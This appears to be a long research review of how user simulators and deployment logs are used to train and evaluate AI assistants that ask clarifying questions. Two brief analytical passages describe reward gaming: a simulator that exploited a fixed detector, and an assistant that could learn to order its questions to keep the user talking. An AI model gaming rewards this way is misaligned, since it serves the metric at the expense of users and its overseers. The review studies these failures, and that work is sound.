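The easiest test would need no new training. Researchers could give each of Suh and colleagues' existing assistants to a separate group of people and collect ratings of the finished documents. If the assistant trained with the instructions-only simulator was rated higher than its untrained version, the side-by-side design would be the likely reason for the earlier result. If the two were rated about the same, the training would be the more likely reason.

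A second experiment would take one base model and train it in four ways, combining each simulator with each reward:

| | Helpfulness reward | CollabLLM's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Role-played simulator | The combination that made no difference with people | The combination that seemed to help |
| Fine-tuned simulator | The combination that people preferred | Not yet tested with people |

All four combinations would need several training runs each and the same goals, including finished articles for the writing tasks. If only the two assistants in the right-hand column did well with people, the reward would be the main cause. If only the two in the bottom row did, realism would matter more. If all but the top-left combination did well, either a specific reward or a realistic user would be enough.

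To find out whether the assistants ask useful clarifying questions, the researchers would also have to count the questions, record whether people could answer them, and check whether the answers changed the document. They should include an untrained assistant told to ask questions, and a version of each trained assistant that isn't allowed to ask any.

### Why the image-description training did transfer

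M R and colleagues also used a role-played simulator to train an assistant to describe photographs, and the assistant helped people more than its base model did. Role-playing alone therefore doesn't prevent training from carrying over to real people.

The reward is an obvious difference, because an assistant that didn't ask about a hidden detail usually lost credit for it. The study with people also measured each assistant's results separately, so only the assistant that asked a question benefited from the answer.

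The task may have mattered just as much. If a person and a simulator have the same information about a photograph, they will give much the same answer when asked what is in its background, though the person's may be briefer or less tidy. People revising a story can react to a draft in many more ways. A predictable simulator may therefore be adequate when real users are themselves fairly predictable, which would fit Suh and colleagues' finding that the choice of simulator made the most difference in creative work.

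One could test this by retraining the image assistant with the same reward but a fine-tuned simulated user, then trying both versions with two groups of people. One group would describe a photograph they could see, and the other would ask for a picture they had only begun to imagine. If predictability is what matters, the two versions should do about equally well with the first group, and the one trained with the more realistic user should do better with the second. The second group would have to judge the pictures themselves, since there would be no target photograph to compare them with.

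## Training against simulators built from real conversations

Suh and colleagues found that people preferred an assistant trained with a simulated user that had learned from WildChat. Other groups have built simulators from records of real users, hoping to give assistants practice with people who are harder to help. The strength of their evidence depends largely on whether they tested the trained assistant with people, on requests that people wrote, or only with another simulator.

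### Thirteen ways to be difficult

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator from Meta that learned in three stages. It first learned to predict a person's next message from 21.2 million examples. It then learned to write a private thought before each message by training on 2,155 conversations from ThoughtTrace, a collection in which users recorded why they sent their messages and what they thought of the replies. Finally, it was trained with reinforcement learning on 24 tasks, one of which required it to be difficult in a specified way.

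To decide what counted as difficult, the researchers had GPT-5.6 search the ThoughtTrace conversations for uncooperative behaviour and sort the results into 13 categories. In the most common category (285 cases), the user judges an answer by a standard they never mentioned. In others, the user adds requirements after work has started (94 cases), refuses to answer a clarifying question or answers only part of it (78), or leaves something out and then blames the assistant for not guessing it.

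The simulator practised these behaviours as a customer talking to a support agent. A judging model scored each conversation:

reward = (2.0e + 1.5p + 1.0n + 0.5c) / 5.0

Here e is how clearly the behaviour appeared, p is how well it was timed, n is how natural it seemed, and c is how well the customer kept to the facts of the case. Because c has only a tenth of the weight, a customer who contradicted those facts throughout could still earn 0.9 if each score runs from 0 to 1. This is a drawback when the simulated customer is used for training, because Li and colleagues' assistant learned to ask less when its simulated user gave unreliable answers.

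The simulator may also be more difficult than the people it learned from. Two thirds of these practice conversations called for one of the 13 behaviours, whereas at most 40% of the 2,155 real conversations contained any, since GPT-5.6 made 862 annotations across them. But this comparison covers only one of the 24 tasks.

The larger version of MIMESIS scored 94.0 out of 100 on RealUserSim, which compares simulated conversations with human ones. The best general model, Claude Opus 5, scored 80.6. Most of the lead came from how the simulator paced the conversation and spread information across it. On the SOUL-Index, a broader test of imitating people, the lead was only 65.7 to 64.9.

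Phan and colleagues also report that a GPT-5.5 agent completed 63.6% of τ-bench tasks with real users, but 82% to 84% when leading general models played the customer. With simulators trained for the purpose, its success rate was within 10.3 points of its rate with real users. However, the older GPT-5.2 also scored 63.6% in the study that compared 31 simulators with 451 people. If Phan and colleagues reused that number, some of the gap exists because GPT-5.5 is a better agent, not because simulated customers are easier to serve.

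They then trained some agents with MIMESIS as the user and others with GPT-5.5 as the user. Across eight kinds of interactive task, the agents trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.5 and those trained with GPT-5.5 averaged 26.1. Adding a coaching step raised the MIMESIS average to 31.1. In this step, another model reads the simulated user's private thought and next message, then writes a note on how the agent's reply could have been better. Training gives more weight to the words in the reply that the agent would have been more likely to choose after reading the note. Since the notes describe how to anticipate the user's needs, they could teach an agent to guess better instead of asking.

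The agents trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine simulated users in the test, none of which were used in training, so they hadn't just learned to work with MIMESIS. But all nine were language models, and Phan and colleagues did not test the agents with people. One of Suh and colleagues' assistants gained 12 points with a simulator that wasn't used in its training, but people still didn't prefer it to the untrained version.

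### A hidden rating as the reward

Naous and colleagues wanted a simulated user that could grade the assistant as well as talk to it, because people often don't say how well they think the assistant did. In one of their examples, the user wants a browser interface for a remote app and the assistant misunderstands. The user writes only "try something different". The simulator records the misunderstanding and a rating of 2 out of 5 in a hidden note.

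The simulator writes a note like this before each message after the first. It learned this from WildChat conversations. WildChat's users left no ratings, so Gemini 3.1 Pro read the conversations and inferred what each user had probably thought. The simulator's hidden rating therefore imitates Gemini's guesses about those users.

The researchers checked these guesses against 909 conversations in which people had rated an assistant that helped them with mathematics or writing. The smallest simulator's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.38 with people's, where 1 is perfect agreement on the order and 0 is no relationship. An untrained model of the same size, prompted to play the user, had a correlation of 0.24. The largest simulator's advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

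The assistant's reward was the average rating over the conversation, which could in principle favor useful questions and penalize needless ones. Suppose a wrong guess is rated 2 and the corrected version 4, for an average of 3. If a sensible question is rated 3 and the draft that follows 5, the average is 4, so asking leads to a higher reward. If the request was already complete, a direct answer might be rated 5, and a question could only lower the average. Whether the simulator rates questions this sensibly is unknown, because the researchers did not measure questions.

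They tested the trained assistants on WildBench's real requests, with Gemini 3.1 Pro checking how many requirements each reply met:

| Simulated user in training | Source of the reward | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | – | 28.8% |
| Role-played | Separate judging model | 39.8% |
| Role-played | The simulated user's rating | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuned, without ratings | Separate judging model | 40.6% |
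| Fine-tuned, with ratings | Separate judging model | 41.1% |
| Fine-tuned, with ratings | The simulated user's rating | 41.4% |

Training with any of these simulated users helped a great deal, and the choice among them made at most 1.7 points of difference. The researchers sampled each assistant's replies three times but apparently trained each assistant only once, so even that difference could come from chance in training. The simulators' ranking agrees with Suh and colleagues' results but adds little support for realistic simulators. Using the simulated user's own rating had a much clearer benefit, cutting the computation needed for training by more than half. As before, asking a useful question could not raise an assistant's WildBench score.

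### A simulated developer who inspects the code

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) built a simulated developer in *SWE-INTERACT* to test coding agents, not to train them. The simulator has the full specification for each of 75 programming tasks and can look through the agent's files. It imitates the most common type of user in SWE-chat, the collection of coding sessions behind RealSWE. This user, the "Expert Nitpicker", writes short, casual messages and keeps finding details to correct.

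In one task, the simulated developer asks the agent for a network connection that carries several separate streams of data, and leaves the internal design to the agent. After seeing the agent's plan, the developer asks for one function to return an error as well. After seeing the first version, it says the settings are wrong and lists the fields they should contain. It then asks for corrections to the usage counters, and later to the function that opens a stream.

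Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when it had the whole specification from the start and 26.7% with the simulated developer. GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. Weaker models lost less. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, fell from 21.3% to 18.7%.

The interactive version is harder, often for reasons that have little to do with asking questions. An agent has to remember requirements that arrive over several messages and repeatedly revise its own code without breaking it. When the researchers had GPT-5.5 label the causes of 287 failed runs, coding mistakes and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels. Misunderstandings and bad assumptions, which a question might have prevented, made up about 14%. Another 12% involved requirements the simulated developer never mentioned, which the researchers regard as probable faults in the test.

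A large drop also doesn't show that the simulated developer is realistic. The researchers tried a neutral user without the nitpicking persona, which introduced the requirements when the agent asked. Both of the strongest models solved 29.3% of the tasks with this user, so most of their drop occurred without the persona. In the matching runs with the persona, GPT-5.5 solved three fewer of the 75 tasks and Opus 4.8 solved five fewer. Changing the model that played the persona mattered just as much, since Opus 4.8 solved 22.7% of the tasks when Opus 4.7 played the developer and 30.7% when GPT-5.5 did.

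The evidence for realism comes from comparing a simulated transcript with a real session, and the two look alike. But the simulated developer has to insist on the exact names in the specification, because the automatic tests check them. A real developer might have accepted the agent's first choice of settings.

### How the builders tested their simulators

| Simulator | Test of the assistant trained with it | What the test measured |
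|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues' WildChat-tuned simulator | People, real requests and other simulators | Which replies people preferred, and judges' scores |
| MIMESIS | Nine other simulators | Success at the task |
| Naous and colleagues' simulator with ratings | Real requests, with an AI judge | Requirements met by one reply |
| SWE-Interact | None: it tests existing agents | Whether the final code was correct |

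None of these groups tested whether people could answer an assistant's questions, whether people's answers improved the result, or whether people thought the questions were worth the trouble. M R and colleagues came closest, but they trained their assistant with a role-played simulator. It is therefore still unknown whether simulators built from real conversations teach assistants to ask better questions.

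### Resemblance and usefulness

Most of these projects report how closely their simulators resemble people. Suh and colleagues argue that a simulator used for training should instead be evaluated by how well people think the resulting assistant performs.

*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) counted a conversation as valid if it conveyed at least 80% of the user's goal, ended properly, avoided basic errors and was classified as human by at least one of three programs that detect simulated users. Real conversations passed 80.2% of the time. Suh and colleagues' simulator passed only 14.1%, yet people preferred the assistant trained with it. The low score may partly reflect the goals used in the test, many of which had up to seven parts. With one-part goals, 56% of the simulator's conversations were valid.

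Gul and colleagues' own simulator, UserLM-2.0, reached 46.2%. They did not train an assistant with it in their main experiments, so it is not yet known whether tripling the share of valid conversations makes a simulator better for training assistants.

Their experiments also show how training a simulator to resemble real users can go wrong. They rewarded one version when a fixed detector classified its output as real, and it settled on a narrow range of message lengths that the detector happened to accept. Only 11.3% of its conversations passed the final test of naturalness, compared with 42.0% for a version with no reward for naturalness. UserLM-2.0 largely avoided this problem because the researchers retrained its detector every 25 steps, and it passed 71.8% of the time. But a new detector trained specifically on UserLM-2.0 gave the simulator's conversations an average 9% chance of being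 real, down from 25% before the reinforcement learning.

Measures of resemblance can also miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) damaged a simulator in ten ways and checked whether sets of measures from three earlier studies gave it lower scores. Each set detected only five or six of the faults. When the researchers told the simulated user to approve broken work, the combined scores went up. An assistant trained with that user would gain little by asking questions, since the user would accept its work anyway.

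Another fault made the simulator end conversations too early. The undamaged simulator talked for longer than real users, so this fault brought its averages closer to theirs, and the researchers' comparison of overall behaviour missed it. A separate check on individual conversations found it. The full set of measures caught all ten faults, though the researchers had designed both the measures and the faults.

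They also compared six simulators on 351 real sessions. The simulator whose ranking of the agents came closest to real users' ranking was not the one that behaved most like real users. This is indirect evidence for Suh and colleagues' objection, because the comparison was about ranking agents, not training them.

Among Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned simulators, the larger ones were better at predicting what real users wrote, and training against them also produced better assistants. Resemblance to real users can still be useful for comparing simulators within one family, though it can mislead when comparing different families.

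### What it costs to ask people

Suh and colleagues accept the practical objection that studies with people are slow and costly. They suggest testing assistants with unfamiliar simulators as a cheaper substitute until somebody finds a better one.

A single study with people is not very expensive. M R and colleagues paid participants $12 an hour plus a $2 bonus, and the median session lasted 53 minutes, so payments for the 76 people in their analysis came to roughly $1,000. The first stage of training MIMESIS took 32 processors almost five days, or about 3,700 processor-hours. A team that can afford to build such a simulator can usually afford to test the finished assistant with people once.

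Testing every design choice this way would take many more people, especially when the differences are small. Suh and colleagues had about 94 people for each pair of assistants, and their margin of error was around four points. Halving that margin would take four times as many people, or about 375 per pair. Naous and colleagues trained five assistants, which makes ten pairs, so comparing them all at that precision would take about 3,750 people.

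Automatic tests are therefore a sensible way to choose which assistants people evaluate, but they could eliminate the ones that ask good clarifying questions. Such an assistant may score lower than others on WildBench, which gives almost no credit for a question, and so never reach the people who would have benefited from it.

### Patience that depends on what is missing

Human studies can also improve the simulators. For example, M R and colleagues propose tying a simulated user's patience to how much important information is still missing. The simulator can track which details it has not yet communicated, so it could become more likely to stop as the important ones come out, though nobody has tested this in training.

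Some simulators already have a crude rule for when to end a conversation. Gul and colleagues reward their simulator for ending a conversation once it has conveyed every part of its goal, and penalise it for ending sooner. The simulated developer in SWE-Interact is meant to continue until it has stated every requirement. Real users may leave earlier, and one of the 13 behaviours in MIMESIS is abandoning a request before the assistant has dealt with it.

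The proposal could also backfire if the reward stayed the same. Suppose a description of the road sign lacks only the horse and buggy (importance 0.9) and the tree (importance 0.5). The user always answers the first question, and answers the second with a probability equal to the share of importance still missing. That probability is 36% (0.5 / 1.4) if the assistant asks about the horse and buggy first, but 64% if it asks about the tree first.

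M R and colleagues' training gave equal credit for every detail. Asking about the horse and buggy first would recover 1.36 details on average, and asking about the tree first would recover 1.64, so the assistant would learn to save its most important question for last to keep the user talking. If details were instead credited by importance, the two orders would only tie, at 1.08 each. The assistant would have a reason to ask about the horse and buggy first only if each question also carried a penalty, because that order usually ends the conversation sooner.

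## Logs of deployed assistants

Logs of deployed assistants record people with real problems who could leave whenever they liked, whereas researchers decide how patient simulated users are. The logs are the best evidence on how often requests are vague and how much trouble it causes when an assistant guesses. They are weaker evidence about training, because they don't record how an assistant learned its behavior.

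### Chat assistants in 2024 and 2025

The early studies describe models that are now several generations old. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, had a language model classify 600 queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It labeled more than 23% of them severely underspecified, meaning that a good answer would be difficult without some missing fact. For example, one person wanted places to park near 72nd Street but didn't say in which city or for how long. GPT-4 usually answered such queries directly or hedged by covering many possibilities. Herlihy and colleagues suspected that this behavior came from training in which people rated single replies.

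Zhang, Bao and colleagues reported a figure of over half for a commercial assistant in 2026, more than twice the other study's, but the two studies had different users and definitions. Neither measured the ambiguity rate.

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied how such conversations continued by using a language model to label each turn in WildChat, in logs from Microsoft's Bing Chat, and in MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person plays the assistant. The AI assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, while their users clarified something in 6%. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that language models are a third as likely as humans to start a clarification, but this compares assistants with users, who have different roles in a conversation. The human assistants in MultiWOZ also asked for clarification in only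 2% of their turns.

The human assistants did ask many more follow-up questions, which seek additional information. Users asked 15.6 times as many of these as the AI assistants did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. Follow-up questions are hard to distinguish from clarifying questions, and much of the annotators' early disagreement was about how to separate them. Some follow-ups probably asked what the user wanted, so the 2% figure may understate how often human assistants clarify.

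People also corrected misunderstandings or rephrased requests more often with AI assistants, in about 23% of their turns, compared with 7% with human assistants. The tasks differed, so we can't attribute the whole difference to questions the assistants didn't ask. In WildChat, users had a 12% chance of having to correct or rephrase something at the start of a conversation, and a 30% chance right after they had already done so once.

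It is hard to predict from a user's message alone how the user will react to the reply. A model that Shaikh and colleagues trained to do this scored 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then built a test, RIFTS, from the messages that the model had classified correctly and most confidently. Existing assistants took the right kind of initiative on only 2.22% of the requests that called for a question. Some of the test's labels are debatable. "What causes tailbone pain?" is labeled as needing clarification, but many people would be happy with a list of common causes.

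### What SWE-chat records

Logs from coding agents are newer and more detailed. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions that developers have recorded with a logging tool called Entire and made public. The tool saves each session with a coding agent and links it to the code that the developer commits. The first release, in April 2026, covered 205 repositories (software projects). By September the collection covered 707 and had more than tripled in size, to almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 user messages. Kim and colleagues based RealSWE on requests from this collection.

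Baumann and colleagues had a language model decide whether each message pushed back against what the agent had just done. They distinguish three kinds of pushback:

- A correction supplies missing context, fixes a misunderstanding or changes the direction of the work.
- A rejection refuses or reverses the agent's work without saying what to do instead.
- A failure report says that the result doesn't work.

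In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3%.

The pushback figure is rough. On 100 messages labelled by two people, the model correctly identified whether a message was pushback 79% of the time and chose the right category 67% of the time. If it made errors at the same rate across all the messages, and every error went in the same direction, the true share could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%. Baumann and colleagues warn against taking such labels at face value.

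Across all the agents, users were also asked questions more often when they wanted code written or changed (6.8% of turns) than when they wanted code explained or tested (2.7%). This difference is desirable, since writing code involves more decisions that the user should make.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in 500,000 interactive sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. In SWE-chat, people interrupted the same product more often than it asked questions. Part of the difference may come from how questions were counted. Baumann and colleagues' example of asking is a tool that shows the user a set of options. If they counted only uses of that tool, they missed questions the agent typed as ordinary text. The two studies also cover different users and mostly different months.

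Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for stopping and for interrupting into groups, of which these were the most common:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
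| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Offering a choice between approaches also helps the agent find out what the user wants, so up to 48% of the stops may have involved a clarifying question. The agent often needed something else from the user, such as a password, permission or a test result. Training on requests with deleted details gives a model little practice at asking for these, because they were never part of the written request.

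The rise with complexity suggests that Claude has some sense of when it is unsure. Anthropic cautions that Claude may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The study did not check whether people's answers improved the work.

### When a correction marks a missed question

When a user corrects an assistant by supplying missing information, a question beforehand might have helped. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who asked for pagination, which splits a long list into parts. The agent built a page that keeps loading more items as the user scrolls, but the developer wanted separate pages to click through. If the agent had asked which kind they meant, the developer could have answered in a few seconds.

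Other corrections look similar, but a question would not have prevented them. In one of Baumann and colleagues' examples, the user points out that the agent overlooked a data field it could have found by looking. A user who writes "I said X not Y" has already given the information, and a user who writes "actually, let's do X instead" may have changed their mind after seeing the result. Users pushed back on 74% of messages about the visual design of websites and apps, perhaps because people often need to see a layout before they know what is wrong with it.

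Corrections also show only the guesses that failed. If agents guess a certain missing detail correctly nine times out of ten, asking every time would bother ten people to spare one of them a correction.

Silence from users also doesn't show that an assistant guessed correctly. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,581 sets of code changes that GitHub's Copilot agent had proposed in response to issues. In 58% of cases, developers gave the agent no further instructions. Projects never accepted 38% of the changes in this group, compared with 22% of those where someone did give further instructions. Even when a project accepted the agent's work without comment, developers often added changes of their own. Only about 22% of all the proposals were accepted without further instructions or extra work from a human.

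### Finding the causes of 16,118 breakdowns

Tang and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They combined the April release of SWE-chat with sessions that developers had saved using another tool, SpecStory, giving 20,574 sessions in total. GPT-5.4 read each whole session and recorded every episode in which the developer's reaction showed that the agent had departed from what the developer had asked for or meant. Each record had to include a quote from the conversation.

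This first pass produced many false alarms. The model sometimes flagged things that hadn't bothered the developer, or attributed faults to the agent that the log couldn't confirm. A second pass therefore checked every record against its quotes and kept 16,118 of 29,896. Two experts then reviewed 200 of the remaining records and judged 93% genuine.

The model also assigned one or more causes to each episode. The last column is an assessment of whether a question could have prevented the problem:

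| Cause | Share of episodes | Would a question have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent failed to follow a clear instruction | 36.49% | Rarely, since it already had the information |
| The log does not reveal the cause | 26.85% | Unknown |
| The instruction was ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent | 15.36% | Often, if the developer knew the answer |
| The agent acted before learning enough about the project | 11.11% | Sometimes, but it could usually have looked |
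| The agent did more than the developer asked | 9.47% | Sometimes, by asking permission |
| The agent lost track of earlier information | 4.30% | Rarely |
| The agent's default habits overrode an explicit preference | 2.44% | Rarely |

Tang and colleagues separately recorded what form each problem took. In 26.95% of episodes, the agent misread what the developer wanted. In 44.10% of those, or about 12% of all episodes, the developer had also left an important gap in the request. These episodes overlap with the 15.36%, so the figures can't be added together.

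Vague instructions therefore caused about 2,480 visible problems, or one for every eight sessions. This count is less certain than one would expect from the 93%, because it depends on the cause labels. The model's label matched the cause the experts eventually agreed on in 72% of 100 sampled episodes, and the two experts had initially agreed on only 65%.

The total also depends heavily on what researchers count. Tang and colleagues found about five episodes per 100 user turns in command-line sessions, most of which came from SWE-chat, while Baumann and colleagues found pushback in nearly half of turns. Tang and colleagues set a stricter standard, and a single episode can include several complaints. Baumann and colleagues count ordinary changes of direction as corrections, though these may not be failures by the agent. Estimates of how many questions an agent should have asked could easily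 differ several-fold for the same reasons.

### The price of a wrong guess

Most of the problems were easy to fix. In 90.50% of Tang and colleagues' episodes, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort and lost trust. Another 8.44% did damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes (0.07%) did damage that was hard to reverse, such as deleting uncommitted work. These figures cover problems of every cause, so those caused by wrong guesses about vague requests may be more or less harmful than average.

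A wrong guess also wastes less time when turns are short. Half of the Claude Code turns in SWE-chat lasted about 20 seconds or less. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of guessing correctly, and a developer would need 15 seconds to read and answer a question. If a wrong guess wastes 20 seconds of waiting and takes another 20 seconds to notice and correct, guessing wastes an average of 0.3 × 40 = 12 seconds, so the agent should guess. If the turn takes ten minutes, guessing wastes an average of 0.3 × 620 = 186 seconds, so the agent should ask.

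An agent that asks a question partway through a task relies on the developer being there to answer. Someone who starts a long task and goes to lunch may return to find that the agent stopped after a minute to ask a question. The best time to ask about such a task is before the developer leaves. Training on artificial tasks seldom teaches this, because simulated users reply at once.

### Who appears in the logs

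The developers in SWE-chat are unusual because they installed a new logging tool and published their sessions. About 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the tool. The collection also misses many failures, because a session doesn't appear if the developer abandons the agent's work and never commits the log. The average session has a success rating of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average would be 58.6 if missing sessions made up 20% of the total and were all rated zero.

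*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of the logging tool, because developers didn't have to install or publish anything extra. It covers 363,624 tasks from 40,565 public GitHub repositories, whether or not the agent succeeded. Nearly all the sessions involve one product, Copilot's cloud agent, and the initial analysis doesn't count clarifying questions. But the collection would be a good place to check whether Tang and colleagues' results hold for a broader group of developers.

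People who struggle may also disappear from the logs over time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. If people who give up are less likely to come back, the logs will increasingly come from users who know how to direct an agent and will underrepresent novices, who might benefit most from good questions if they could answer them.

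People who keep using an assistant learn what they need to tell it. *Programming by Chat* (Tang and Xu, 2026) analysed 74,998 messages from developers and found that they tended to refine the agent's output step by step instead of specifying the whole task at the start. This makes sense when an agent acts immediately and is easy to correct, so the vagueness in the logs is partly a response to the assistants people were using. If an assistant asked more questions, some people might write fuller requests to avoid them, while others might write less and wait to be asked. The ambiguity rate, which determined whether CollabLLM did better than its base model, could therefore change after a company introduced a new assistant.

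### Why logs can't identify the training

Anthropic says that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. It doesn't describe the practice tasks or compare Claude with a version that never had this training. Companies keep most of their models' training private, so outsiders can't tell whether a deployed assistant learned to ask from tasks with details removed, simulated users, real conversations or written instructions. Anthropic says that a product feature, Claude Code's planning mode, may also affect how often Claude asks.

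Changes over time in these logs can't be attributed to a particular kind of training. Tang and colleagues cite a developers' pushback rate of 41% from the first release of SWE-chat, compared with 46% in September. Over the same period, the share of agent-written code that developers kept rose from 44% to 59%. The models had changed by then, but so had the users and the mix of products, with Claude Code's share of sessions falling from 85% to 69%.

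### Assigning live requests at random

A company could run a randomised test on real requests by training two copies of a model in the same way, except that one would also practise on synthetic underspecified tasks. Both would have the same tools and instructions, and the product would randomly assign one of them to each session a consenting user started. A third group of sessions could use the copy without the extra practice but with an instruction to ask when unsure.

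The main comparison should include every session, even those without questions:

effect = average result with the synthetic training − average result without it

Comparing only the sessions in which an assistant asked a question would be misleading, because assistants may ask more often on harder tasks. The comparison should measure the user's total time, whether they kept the work and whether they gave up. Counting corrections alone would not be enough, since an assistant could prevent most of them by asking ten questions about every task. Reviewers who don't know which assistant was involved should also label a sample of opening requests as vague or complete, so the company can see whether the training adds needless questions.

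A second random choice could measure the value of the questions. When the trained assistant is about to ask something, the product could show the user a random half of the questions and tell the assistant to act on its best guess for the rest. The difference in results would estimate V, the value of a question, to real users, minus the effort of answering. The product should always show requests for permission to do something dangerous.

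The company would also have to decide whether to assign an assistant to each session or to each person. Assigning by session gives more precise results, because each person tries both assistants. But someone who gets questions on Monday may write a more detailed request on Tuesday, when they have the other assistant. Assigning each person to one assistant for several weeks would show how they adapt.

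A large company has enough sessions to run such a test. If 12% of sessions contained a correction that supplies missing information and the training reduced this to 10%, about 3,800 sessions with each assistant would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Assigning people instead of sessions would require more sessions, because one person's sessions tend to resemble each other. SWE-chat's sessions come from only 589 people, whereas Anthropic analysed hundreds of thousands of sessions for each of its studies.

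Academic researchers could run a smaller version with an open coding agent. They could randomly assign volunteers to use the agent on their own projects with either CLARITI or its untrained base model placed in front of it. The volunteers would probably be early adopters again, but random assignment would spread them evenly between the two models.
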